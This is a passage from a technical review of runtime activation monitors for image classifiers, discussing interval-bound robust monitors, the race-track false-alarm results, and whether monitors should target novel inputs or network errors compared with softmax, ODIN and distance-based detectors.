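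These results also cast doubt on zero as the threshold for on/off patterns. The evidence that a neuron has a single meaning is clearest for strong values, and many weak values seem to have little effect on the network's answer. A higher threshold might therefore give more meaningful bits, though zero worked best in the object-detector experiment by Olber and colleagues.

Unrelated inputs can also activate the same neuron, which poses a further difficulty. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, but the same contribution can come from very different inputs. One neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking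 tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have nothing else in common. An activation monitor reads only the neuron's value, so this neuron could not help it tell the two inputs apart.

A follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers knew what they were looking for and could choose neurons to match, but a monitor for novel inputs has no such target.

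Most of this evidence comes from language models, while most activation monitors watch image networks. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, an unfamiliar object could still produce familiar values, as with the dog that has fur. The rotated axes of Lukina and colleagues and the mixed directions in the ResNet-50 experiment also suggest that the axes easiest to interpret are not necessarily the best for detecting novelty.

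## How can false alarms from small input changes be ruled out?

Cheng tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track, where a neural network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. The monitors often warned when nothing unusual was happening and the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD). Cheng attributes such false alarms to factors like tiny changes in lighting over the day, which the training images only partly covered. The network could handle these changes, but they could push a hidden neuron's value outside the set recorded from the training images.

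For automated driving, Cheng considers even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent unacceptable. Enlarging the accepted region with validation images, as in the 2018 design, did not solve the problem. Cheng instead calculates how far a small change in the input can move each hidden value and accepts that whole range from the start.

### Building a robust monitor

The engineer chooses a watched layer, an earlier layer p at which the changes occur (p = 0 is the input itself), and a maximum change Δ. The program then does the following for each training input:

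1. Compute the values at layer p.
2. Let each of these values vary independently by up to Δ in either direction, and calculate a guaranteed lower bound l and upper bound u for every watched neuron.
3. Add these bounds to the abstraction, in place of the feature vector.

In a box monitor, each neuron's interval runs from the smallest l to the largest u over all training inputs. In an on/off monitor with threshold c, the neuron's bit for each training input is 1 if l > c, 0 if u ≤ c, and "either" if the range from l to u crosses c. With several bits per neuron, the monitor stores every code that a value in that range can produce.

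At runtime, the monitor looks up the new feature vector as before. All the additional work happens during construction.

### Interval bound propagation

Step 2 requires bound propagation. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, calculates one range per neuron, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each range by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b gives new centres Wμ + b and new radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

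Take the training input (0.5, 0.2), with Δ = 0.1 at the input layer and two watched neurons, n₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂):

| | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Radius | (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 | (1 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Range before ReLU | [0.5, 1.1] | [−0.5, 0.3] |
| Range after ReLU | [0.5, 1.1] | [0, 0.3] |
| Bit, with threshold 0 | 1 | either |

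An ordinary monitor would store only 10, the pattern of the training input, while the robust monitor stores both 10 and 11. The nearby input (0.58, 0.12) produces the pattern 11, so it would trigger a warning from the ordinary monitor but not from the robust one.

Accepting all patterns within Hamming distance 1 would also have prevented this false alarm, but it would have accepted 00, which no input within Δ can produce because n₁ never falls below 0.5. In a larger layer, a small change in lighting might flip five bits at once, which a Hamming distance of 2 would not cover. The robust monitor accepts either value only for the bits that the calculation cannot determine, however many there are. Similarly, a robust box has a wider margin for neurons that react strongly to the input.

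### What the monitor guarantees

According to Cheng's lemma, the robust monitor warns about an input only if every training input differs from it by more than Δ in at least one value at layer p.

To prove this, suppose there were such a training input. The new input's values at layer p would then be among those step 2 allowed for, so each watched neuron's value would lie within its calculated bounds. The abstraction contains everything within those bounds, so the monitor would have accepted the new input, which contradicts the warning.

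Cheng's monitor keeps all training inputs in one set. If a monitor has a separate region for each class, the lemma also requires the network to predict, for the changed input, the class under which the training input was recorded, so a small change that turns the prediction from "car" into "truck" can still trigger a warning.

The bounds also have to allow for rounding, since computers don't calculate with exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis directly on floating-point numbers, so the bounds contain every value the network can compute.

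A more serious limitation is that few real images lie within a small Δ of a training image. A slight camera movement shifts the edge of a lane marking by a pixel or two, which changes some pixels from dark to bright. With Δ applied to the pixels, the lemma covers a second photograph from the same position in slightly different light, but not most frames from a moving vehicle. The robust monitor may still accept those frames because its region is larger, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

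### Storing "either" in a BDD

A 40-bit pattern with 20 bits marked "either" stands for about a million patterns. A BDD needs no test for a bit marked "either", so it stores all of these patterns with 20 tests, one for each remaining bit.

This avoids an exponential blow-up for a single training input. But the BDD for the whole dataset represents the union of thousands of such sets, so it can still grow large, as with ordinary on/off monitors.

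### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

Interval propagation ignores how the values of different neurons vary together. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron n₃ = ReLU(n₁ − n₂). From the ranges above, interval propagation gives n₃ a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. But n₁ equals 0.5 only at the input (0.4, 0.3), where n₂ is 0, and n₂ equals 0.3 only at (0.6, 0.1), where n₁ is 1.1. The intervals therefore allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce, which *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the wrapping effect.

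Cheng names zonotopes and star sets as alternatives. Both record how each neuron's value depends on the input. A star set is like a zonotope with additional linear constraints on the coefficients of its direction vectors. For a neuron like n₂, which may be on or off within the allowed range, a zonotope encloses the possible pairs of values before and after ReLU in a parallelogram, while an approximate star set encloses them in a tighter triangle. The exact star set method splits the set into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, so the number of sets can double with every such neuron.

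In *NNV* (2020), Tran, Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The table shows for how many networks each method could determine whether one safety property holds, and the range it gives for n₃ in the example.

| Method | Range of n₃ | Networks settled | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.2, 1.1] | not in the comparison | – |
| Zonotope | [0.475, 1.013] | 2 of 45 | 3 s |
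| Approximate star set | [0.475, 1.0] | 29 of 45 | 52 s |
| Exact star set | [0.5, 1.0] | 45 of 45 | 1,371 s |

The zonotope does well in the example but poorly on the aircraft networks, where the property covers a large region of inputs. Tran and colleagues consider zonotopes better suited to very small input regions, which are the kind a monitor with a small Δ uses.

Computing time matters more for a monitor than for a single safety proof, because the program repeats the calculation for every training input. At the average times per network in this comparison, 60,000 inputs would take a little over an hour with zonotopes, 19 hours with approximate star sets and three weeks with exact star sets. Larger networks would take longer and smaller input regions less time, so these figures are only useful for comparing the methods. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running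 the network twice, and Cheng used it for the race-track monitors.

### How deep networks swell the accepted region

Each layer's ranges are computed from the previous layer's, so the errors accumulate. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures the accumulated error by tightness, which is the width of the smallest correct range divided by the width of the range from interval propagation. For n₃, tightness is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

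They proved that in networks with random weights and no ReLU, tightness falls roughly with the square root of a layer's width and exponentially with the number of layers. The proofs have since been checked in the Lean proof language. A single middle layer of 500 neurons already reduces tightness to 0.056. They also measured a four-layer CIFAR-10 image network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. Its tightness was 0.001, so the interval bounds on its outputs were about a thousand times too wide.

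Bounds this loose can make a monitor useless. A box built from them can contain almost any feature vector. An on/off monitor accepts every pattern, and so never warns, if even one training input gets "either" for every watched neuron. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms also raised few warnings of any kind. Loose bounds could explain this, though Cheng doesn't identify the cause.

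One remedy is to apply Δ at a later layer, so that the bounds pass through fewer layers. If Δ is applied at the layer directly before the watched one, interval propagation gives the exact range of each neuron and loses only the information about which values occur together. Applying Δ at the watched layer itself would give a box the fixed margin δ described earlier.

The drawback is that Δ then no longer describes a change in the image. A slight change in brightness may move some value at layer p by more than Δ, and the lemma doesn't cover that case. The engineer can measure how far real lighting changes move those values, but measurements on a sample of images don't prove a limit for all images.

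### Describing the lighting itself

Letting every pixel vary independently allows many changes that lighting could not cause, such as random noise. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead models changes in brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value v with ψv + φ, where ψ and φ are the same for the whole image.

In the example, suppose both inputs shift by the same amount φ, between −0.1 and 0.1. Then 2x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.8 + φ and x₁ − 3x₂ becomes −0.1 − 2φ. The ranges after ReLU shrink to [0.7, 0.9] and [0, 0.1], a third of their former widths. To get these narrower ranges, the program has to track φ through the layers, which it can do with a zonotope or star set.

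In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), Le, Duong and colleagues bounded how much an unknown phase rotation, shared by all the received symbols, could distort images that a neural network decodes from radio signals. Treating it as one rotation instead of independent changes to every symbol lowered the median error bound by up to 41 percent. A monitor that assumed a single shared change would give a narrower guarantee, however, covering an even change in brightness but not a shadow across half the image.

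### The race-track result

The best ordinary monitor on Cheng's race track raised false alarms on 0.62 percent of images. The robust version cut this by 80 percent, to 0.125 percent. The two monitors had roughly the same detection rate for scenes missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give 10 frames per second as a realistic rate for a car's perception system. At that rate, the ordinary monitor would raise about 223 false alarms an hour and the robust one 45, or one every 80 seconds. Successive frames look alike, so the alarms would probably come in bursts. A system could wait for three warnings in a row before reacting, but a car at 100 km/h would travel another 5.6 metres during the 0.2-second delay.

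If the other settings stay the same, the robust region always contains the ordinary one, so false alarms cannot become more frequent. The finding that detection hardly suffered is more informative. But Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary and reports it in one paragraph, without the number of images, the value of Δ or the detection rates. The percentages would fit five false alarms for the ordinary monitor and one for the robust monitor among 800 images, though other sample sizes are possible. With 800 images, the robust monitor's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7 percent.

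The evaluation also doesn't compare the robust monitor with an ordinary one whose margin was widened until it raised equally few false alarms, so we can't tell whether the calculated bounds worked better than a simple margin.

In this experiment, the monitor was supposed to accept slight changes in lighting but warn about darkness, so Δ had to cover only the slight changes. Researchers who count only new classes as OOD would want a detector to accept the dark images too.

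Newer detectors based on models that combine images and text have the same underlying problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that changes in style and image quality moved the scores of some familiar images closer to those of unfamiliar ones.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the race-track result. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cites the 2021 conference version of Cheng's paper only for its multi-bit encoding. *Monitizer* describes reproducing and comparing monitor results as generally difficult in the field. The recent box monitor by Yahiaoui and colleagues relies on its graded score to tolerate small deviations.

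### Training networks for tighter bounds

Cheng planned to study how to train networks that are easier to monitor. Certified training offers a starting point. It usually aims to produce networks whose answers provably don't change under small input changes, and the leading methods do this by including interval bounds in the training loss.

Mao and colleagues compared several such methods on the same four-layer architecture, for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel:

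| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no interval bounds | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| Interval bounds as a mild penalty (IBP-R) | 0.033 | 78.2% |
| Full interval training | 0.803 | 63.0% |

Full interval training makes the bounds nearly exact but lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. The mild penalty lowers it by only 3 points, but its bounds are still about 30 times too wide. This loss of accuracy is hard to justify for the sake of a monitor, because the network itself makes more errors.

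Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found better compromises by tuning the settings of existing methods more carefully. But for larger input changes, they found that progress had stalled and the oldest interval method was still among the best. They also showed that the common practice of tuning on the test images had made earlier results look better than they were.

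These methods mostly target the network's outputs, but a robust monitor needs tight bounds at the watched layer. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) turns interval bounds inside the network into training penalties. An engineer could try such penalties at the watched layer.

Making the hidden values more stable in practice is not enough to rule out false alarms. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that adversarial training limits how far small changes to familiar inputs move their features, which may well reduce false alarms in an ordinary monitor. But the adversarially trained network in the table had the loosest interval bounds of the three, so a robust monitor built on it with intervals could still accept far too many inputs.

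## Does a warning mean a new kind of input or a wrong answer?

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. The table sorts inputs by whether they are familiar and whether the network classifies them correctly. The photographs are CIFAR-10 examples from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues' *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, some artificially brightened.

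| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | an ordinary cat, classified as a cat | an ordinary frog, classified as a ship |
| Novel input: new condition | a very bright cat, classified as a cat | a very bright ship, classified as a plane |
| Novel input: new class | impossible | a scooter, classified as a car |

A novelty monitor should warn about both kinds of novel input, and an error monitor should warn about everything in the right-hand column. Both should warn about new classes, because the network can't classify them correctly. The two targets differ for the bright cat and the ordinary frog. A monitor that uses on/off patterns or boxes gives the same warning in every case, so a user can't tell from the warning alone which kind of input caused it.

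### What the 2018 monitor caught

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested how well their on/off monitor detects errors. Their MNIST network has two convolutional and five fully connected layers, and it classified 98.81 percent of the validation images correctly. For each Hamming distance γ, they counted the validation images that triggered a warning and how many of those the network had misclassified. Every image showed a known digit, so the experiment did not measure how well the monitor detects new kinds of input.

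| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures and the network's error rate of 1.19 percent, and do not appear in the paper itself. For 10,000 images, the monitor caught 82 of the 119 errors at γ = 0, 44 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 2.

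According to the paper's abstract, the monitor catches a significant portion of the misclassifications with few false alarms. That description is fair for γ = 0, but at γ = 2 the monitor missed 84 percent of the misclassifications, and discarding the flagged images lowered the error rate only from 1.19 to 1.01 percent.

The warnings at γ = 2 were still informative, since a flagged image was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But raising γ from 1 to 2 removed 25 of the 44 detections along with 116 false alarms. The share of 31.66 percent is also based on only about 60 warnings, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 21 and 44 percent.

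The second experiment used road signs from GTSRB, with a monitor for the stop sign only. The counts in the last two columns assume a total of 240 images, which is consistent with all the published percentages.

| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Warnings | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 |
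| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 |

If these counts are right, raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only two detections, a much better trade than on MNIST. But with only 11 warnings at γ = 3, the true share of warnings that flag real errors could be anywhere from 28 to 79 percent. We also can't calculate what share of the errors the monitor caught, because the network's error rate of 3.27 percent covers all 43 kinds of sign and the paper gives no separate rate for the images that the stop-sign monitor checked.

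### When every wrong answer counts as a novelty

Henzinger and colleagues set out to detect new classes. They describe failure prediction, the search for wrong answers on inputs that are not novel, as a separate and complementary task. But in their experiments, a true positive is any wrong prediction that triggers a warning because its feature vector lies outside the boxes. A misclassified image from a known class can therefore count as a detected novelty.

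How much this matters depends on the network's accuracy and the mix of test images. If a network is trained on five of the MNIST digits and classifies them with 99 percent accuracy, the test set contains about 5,000 novel images and the network makes only about 50 ordinary errors, so the two ways of counting give nearly the same result.

On CIFAR-10, the difference can be large. With nine known classes, the test set contains 9,000 familiar images and 1,000 novel ones. A network with 71 percent accuracy, the lowest among the CIFAR-10 networks tested, would misclassify 2,610 of the familiar images, and these errors would make up 72 percent of the images counted as novel. A high detection rate would then be weak evidence that the monitor detects new classes well.

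Wu and colleagues object to this definition for the same reason. They define the target separately for each output class, so the monitor for the digit 3 should reject anything that isn't a 3. But this target includes clothing images as well as 8s misread as 3s, as they acknowledge when describing possible misses. Combining the two hardly matters in their MNIST test, because the test contains 10,000 clothing images and only about 76 misclassified digits.

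### Boxes around mistakes

Wu and colleagues also change the monitor itself, by adding their second set of boxes, the one around training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to a class. The monitor looks up both sets for the predicted class and gives one of three verdicts:

- *accept*, if the feature vector lies only in a box of correct predictions
- *uncertain*, if it lies in boxes of both kinds
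- *reject*, if it lies in no box of correct predictions

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two watched neurons, v₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ and v₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂. It predicts class 1 whenever v₁ is larger than v₂. Six training inputs lead to this prediction:

| Training inputs | True class | Feature vectors | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | (0.08, 0.06) and (0.18, 0.16) | [0.08, 0.18] × [0.06, 0.16] |
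| (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | (0.70, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.70) | [0.70, 0.80] × [0.60, 0.70] |
| (0.3, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.35) | 2 | (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38) | [0.29, 0.39] × [0.28, 0.38] |

The third box encloses the mistakes. (The paper lists slightly different boxes, drawn around the output values, but they lead to the same verdicts on its two new inputs.) These three boxes don't overlap, so the monitor never returns "uncertain". The next table adds a third new input and shows what would happen if a single box enclosed all four correct predictions.

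| New input | Feature vector | Verdict with two boxes | Verdict with a single box |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.1) | (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.56) | reject, in no box | accept |
| (0.35, 0.3) | (0.34, 0.33) | reject, only in the box of mistakes | uncertain |

The single box covers the gap between the two clusters, including the whole box of mistakes. Without the verdict "uncertain", the monitor would accept inputs that resemble known errors. The monitor still accepts the input (0.6, 0.5), which lies in the gap but resembles none of the recorded mistakes.

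The monitor rejects one feature vector in the table because it resembles earlier mistakes and the other because it resembles nothing in the record. Wu and colleagues merge these cases into one verdict, but an engineer could report them separately, the first as a hint of an ordinary error and the second as a hint of a novel input.

Accurate networks make few mistakes on their training data, which makes it hard to build boxes of mistakes. The MNIST network of Wu and colleagues misclassified 0.24 percent of 60,000 training images, or about 14 per predicted digit. That is too few for a box to enclose the usual range of values of 40 neurons. The road-sign network from 2018 misclassified only about eight training images in total, so most of its 43 classes would have no box of mistakes. Errors on held-out images would provide more examples.

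### The argument for counting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it detects the network's errors, whether or not the input was novel. In their view, novelty detection became a popular substitute for error detection because researchers assumed that a network answers correctly on inputs similar to its training data.

First, nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. In one experiment, a network classified 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When the images were brightened in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. It is arbitrary to pick one of these steps as the point where the images become "out of distribution", but anyone with labelled images can check whether an answer is wrong.

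Their other objection would apply even with a perfect boundary, because a perfect novelty detector would still reject the bright cat that the network classifies correctly and accept the ordinary frog that it misclassifies as a ship. To measure the effect, they used three image datasets, two networks per dataset and nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three sets of new classes, three distortions and three attacks that alter images to cause errors. In the resulting 54 test scenarios, they simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels.

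In more than half of the scenarios with new classes, this perfect detector missed over 7 percent of the network's errors. It missed more in the scenarios with distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7 percent figure depends on how many novel images the test contains. At 93.7 percent accuracy, a network makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94 percent. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 730, or 14 percent. Novel inputs may well be rare in actual use, and in that case even a perfect novelty detector would miss most errors.

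The choice of target also changed which monitor looked best. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for novelty. Averaged over all scenarios, a version of it without clustering caught 75 percent of the errors, and 68 percent of its warnings were correct. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised recall to 77 percent with almost no effect on precision. The precision is far higher than in the 2018 MNIST experiment, but these tests deliberately include many inputs the network gets wrong.

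*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set warning thresholds, uses the same target. It defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of where the input comes from.

### Why novelty may still deserve its own monitor

Engineers need labelled examples of a condition to count the network's errors under it, and they can't collect examples of conditions they haven't thought of. A novelty monitor takes a more cautious approach and treats the network's answers as unreliable wherever there is little relevant training data, even if an answer happens to be right.

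The 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, uses a separate monitor to detect new kinds of input. This monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges before the network processes it. A box monitor then checks the network's hidden values. The table, calculated from the study's results, compares the two monitors when each works alone.

| Test images | Network wrong | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct answers rejected | Image check: errors caught | Image check: correct answers rejected |
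|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 22% | 12% | 76% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

On both normal and foggy images, the image check was no more likely to reject wrong answers than correct ones, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. It detected unusual images, but it didn't identify which of them the network had misclassified. The box monitor did better than chance on both kinds of images, although it missed about four in five errors.

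Under strong noise, the box monitor did much worse than chance. This may be because it checks the hidden values behind each runway the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when the network detects none. The image check rejected every noisy image, which is sensible when the network gets 82 percent of them wrong.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the two monitors complement each other. They accept frequent rejections in fog or noise because such conditions should be rare. With a third monitor for the aircraft's position, the system caught 48 percent of the errors on normal images, but it also rejected 39 percent of the correct answers, which they consider too many for a safety-critical system.

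*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's hidden values contain the features that its final stage needs to locate the runway. If the features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the output looks confident. This check does not directly test whether the input is new or the answer is wrong. The paper calls inputs that fail the check "out of model scope", a term that Guérin and colleagues use for inputs the network gets wrong. The two definitions can give different results, because a network may detect all the relevant features and still calculate the wrong position.

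### Hidden values add little to confidence

Recent experiments suggest that methods designed to detect new kinds of input are poor at finding ordinary errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 19 existing detectors on networks trained on ImageNet. The test images were distorted, unusually difficult or drawn in different styles, but they all belonged to known classes, so the detectors had only wrong answers to find.

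On a ViT-B/16 network, plain softmax confidence separated wrong from correct answers much better than two distance-based scores did. Its AUROC was 85.4 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for the distance to the nearest training vectors and 42.3 percent for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the class averages relative to the usual spread. Both distances did worse than guessing, which gives 50 percent. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

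According to Shin and Kim, this happens because distances between feature vectors mostly reflect how clearly an input belongs to one class and not another, which the softmax confidence already measures. Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training vectors vary most. It then uses the remaining directions to measure how far the input's vector is from the 100th-nearest training vector of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the softmax confidence.

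This combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 379 of 385 tests by AUROC, and the exceptions were negligible. But the gains were small, averaging between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points on the three networks that Shin and Kim report in detail. Like box monitors, the method can't detect an error if the input looks typical of the wrong class.

None of these detectors uses boxes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well a box monitor predicts errors on ImageNet. Henzinger and colleagues tried applying a softmax threshold to the inputs their boxes accepted, and found no combination that was clearly better.

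The spectral detector by Arunan J averaged an AUROC of 79.0 percent on CIFAR-10, while softmax confidence reached only 50.5 percent. This seems to contradict Shin and Kim, but the comparison may understate how well softmax confidence works. An AUROC no better than guessing is surprising for a network with 94 percent accuracy, and Shin and Kim measured about 79 percent for softmax on distorted CIFAR-100 images. Removing the frequency analysis that motivated the spectral detector raised its AUROC from 90.9 to 95.8 percent in the one training run tested.

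### One score for each target

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores with separate thresholds. One score measures how familiar the input is and the other how trustworthy the predicted label is, and the system accepts an answer only if both are high enough. The paper evaluates the scores together by how well they accept correct answers while rejecting both novel inputs and ordinary errors.

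One example shows why it is useful to judge novelty detection and error detection together. Training a CIFAR-100 network with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another, improved its detection of MNIST digits as novel. But it also made softmax confidence worse at identifying errors on familiar images, and the combined result was worse than with ordinary training.

Li and colleagues measure joint performance with the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for accepting correct answers. On CIFAR-100, adding a novelty score to softmax confidence raised F1 from 57.0 to at most 59.2 percent when the novel images were very different from the known ones, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 percent when they were similar.

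Part of this gain is automatic. Li and colleagues choose the best thresholds on the test images, and a low enough threshold switches a score off, so two scores can never do worse than one. A fairer test used thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 as the novel data and applied them to MNIST. F1 was 24.4 percent with confidence alone, 24.9 percent with the novelty score alone and 26.0 percent with both. With thresholds chosen on the MNIST test itself, both scores together would have reached 31.9 percent. Choosing thresholds on a different kind of novelty therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding the novelty score to confidence.

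## How do these monitors compare with other novelty detectors?

Most other detectors also work with a network that is already trained. They compute a score from its raw outputs or from a feature vector, usually taken from the last hidden layer, and warn if the score passes a threshold. In the table, z₁, …, zₙ are the raw outputs for n classes and v is the feature vector.

| Detector | Score | Sign of a novel input |
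|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest value of exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) | low |
| ODIN | the same, with every z divided by T, after a small change to the input | low |
| Energy | −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | smallest value of (v − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ_c) over all classes c | high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from v to the k-th nearest training vector | high |

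Maximum softmax probability is the usual baseline, but it fails when the network is overconfident. The digit classifier described at the start gave about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures a probability of at least 95 percent, so a 95 percent threshold would accept those pictures.

ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to the baseline. One is to divide the raw outputs by a temperature T greater than 1, which counteracts the way the exponential exaggerates differences between them. For outputs of 5, 2 and 1, raising T from 1 to 3 lowers the top probability from 94 to 61 percent. In the clothing test, Cheng and colleagues found that T = 3 and a threshold of 60 percent filtered out many of the clothing pictures without hurting performance on digits. With T = 1,000, a common setting, the top probability is almost exactly 1/n, where n is the number of classes, plus a small amount proportional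 to the gap between the largest output and the average output, so the score depends almost entirely on that gap.

ODIN also replaces the input x with x + ε · sign(∂ log p/∂x), where p is the top probability and ε is small. This moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident. Liang's team observed that the two changes together widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

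The energy score depends on the overall size of the outputs, which softmax ignores. Outputs of (5, 2, 1) and (1, −2, −3) both give a top probability of 94 percent, but their energies are −5.07 and −1.07, so the second input looks more suspicious.

In the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and the covariance matrix C contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two neurons have mean 0, variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The vector (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) has 20, because the neurons rarely move in opposite directions. A box from −2 to 2 on both axes accepts both vectors.

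Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the data, but they must store the training vectors. Yahiaoui and colleagues see boxes as a compromise, more flexible than one average per class and more compact than the full set of training vectors.

### A softmax threshold is a box

Once the user chooses a threshold, each of these detectors also has an accepted region. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a softmax threshold is a special case of their own monitor. The watched layer is the softmax output, and each class has one box, which bounds the probability of that class between the threshold α and 1 and leaves the other probabilities unbounded. With three classes and α = 0.9, the box for the first class is [0.9, 1] × (−∞, ∞) × (−∞, ∞). The bounds don't come from data, so this monitor needs no training.

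A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance gives an ellipsoid around each class average. A threshold on the distance to the single nearest neighbour gives a ball of the same size around every training vector. The on/off monitor that stores its patterns in an array is also a nearest-neighbour detector, but it uses Hamming distance instead of Euclidean distance.

Box and on/off monitors are guaranteed to accept every input they recorded. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 has the same guarantee, because a stored vector is at distance zero from itself, but softmax, energy and Mahalanobis detectors do not.

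### The first comparison with boxes

Henzinger's team compared boxes with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, using networks trained on the first k classes of a dataset and tested on all its classes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also compared the boxes with on/off patterns in the last hidden layer.

The softmax thresholds were set high because the networks were confident about almost every input. For a Fashion-MNIST network with three known classes, most outputs gave one or two of the classes a probability of practically zero, even for pictures from a fourth, unknown class. The thresholds were also adjusted for the number of classes, since the top probability among n classes can't fall below 1/n. A threshold of 0.9 became 0.95 with two known classes and 0.91 with nine. Even so, softmax thresholds did poorly when there were only a few known classes.

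That finding favours boxes, but the experiment doesn't measure the size of the advantage well. The two softmax thresholds were fixed in advance, so softmax and boxes had different false-alarm rates. A fairer test would have adjusted α until both methods raised the same number of false alarms, then compared how many novelties each caught. The results also appear only as bar charts.

Boxes were much faster than on/off patterns in the timings given earlier. But a softmax threshold takes one comparison and no preparation, so boxes are worth the small amount of extra computation only if they detect more.

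### An independent test with results close to guessing

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared boxes, ODIN and a detector that reconstructs the input image and warns if the reconstruction is poor. Its 79 test sets covered new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changed conditions such as fog, and images altered to cause errors. The classifier was LeNet, a small network with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer.

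They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For D detections, M misses, F false alarms and S correct non-alarms, it equals (DS − FM) / √((D + F)(D + M)(S + F)(S + M)). It is 1 if every decision is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every decision is wrong. The 2018 on/off monitor for MNIST digits, with γ = 0, has an MCC of 0.25 for detecting errors.

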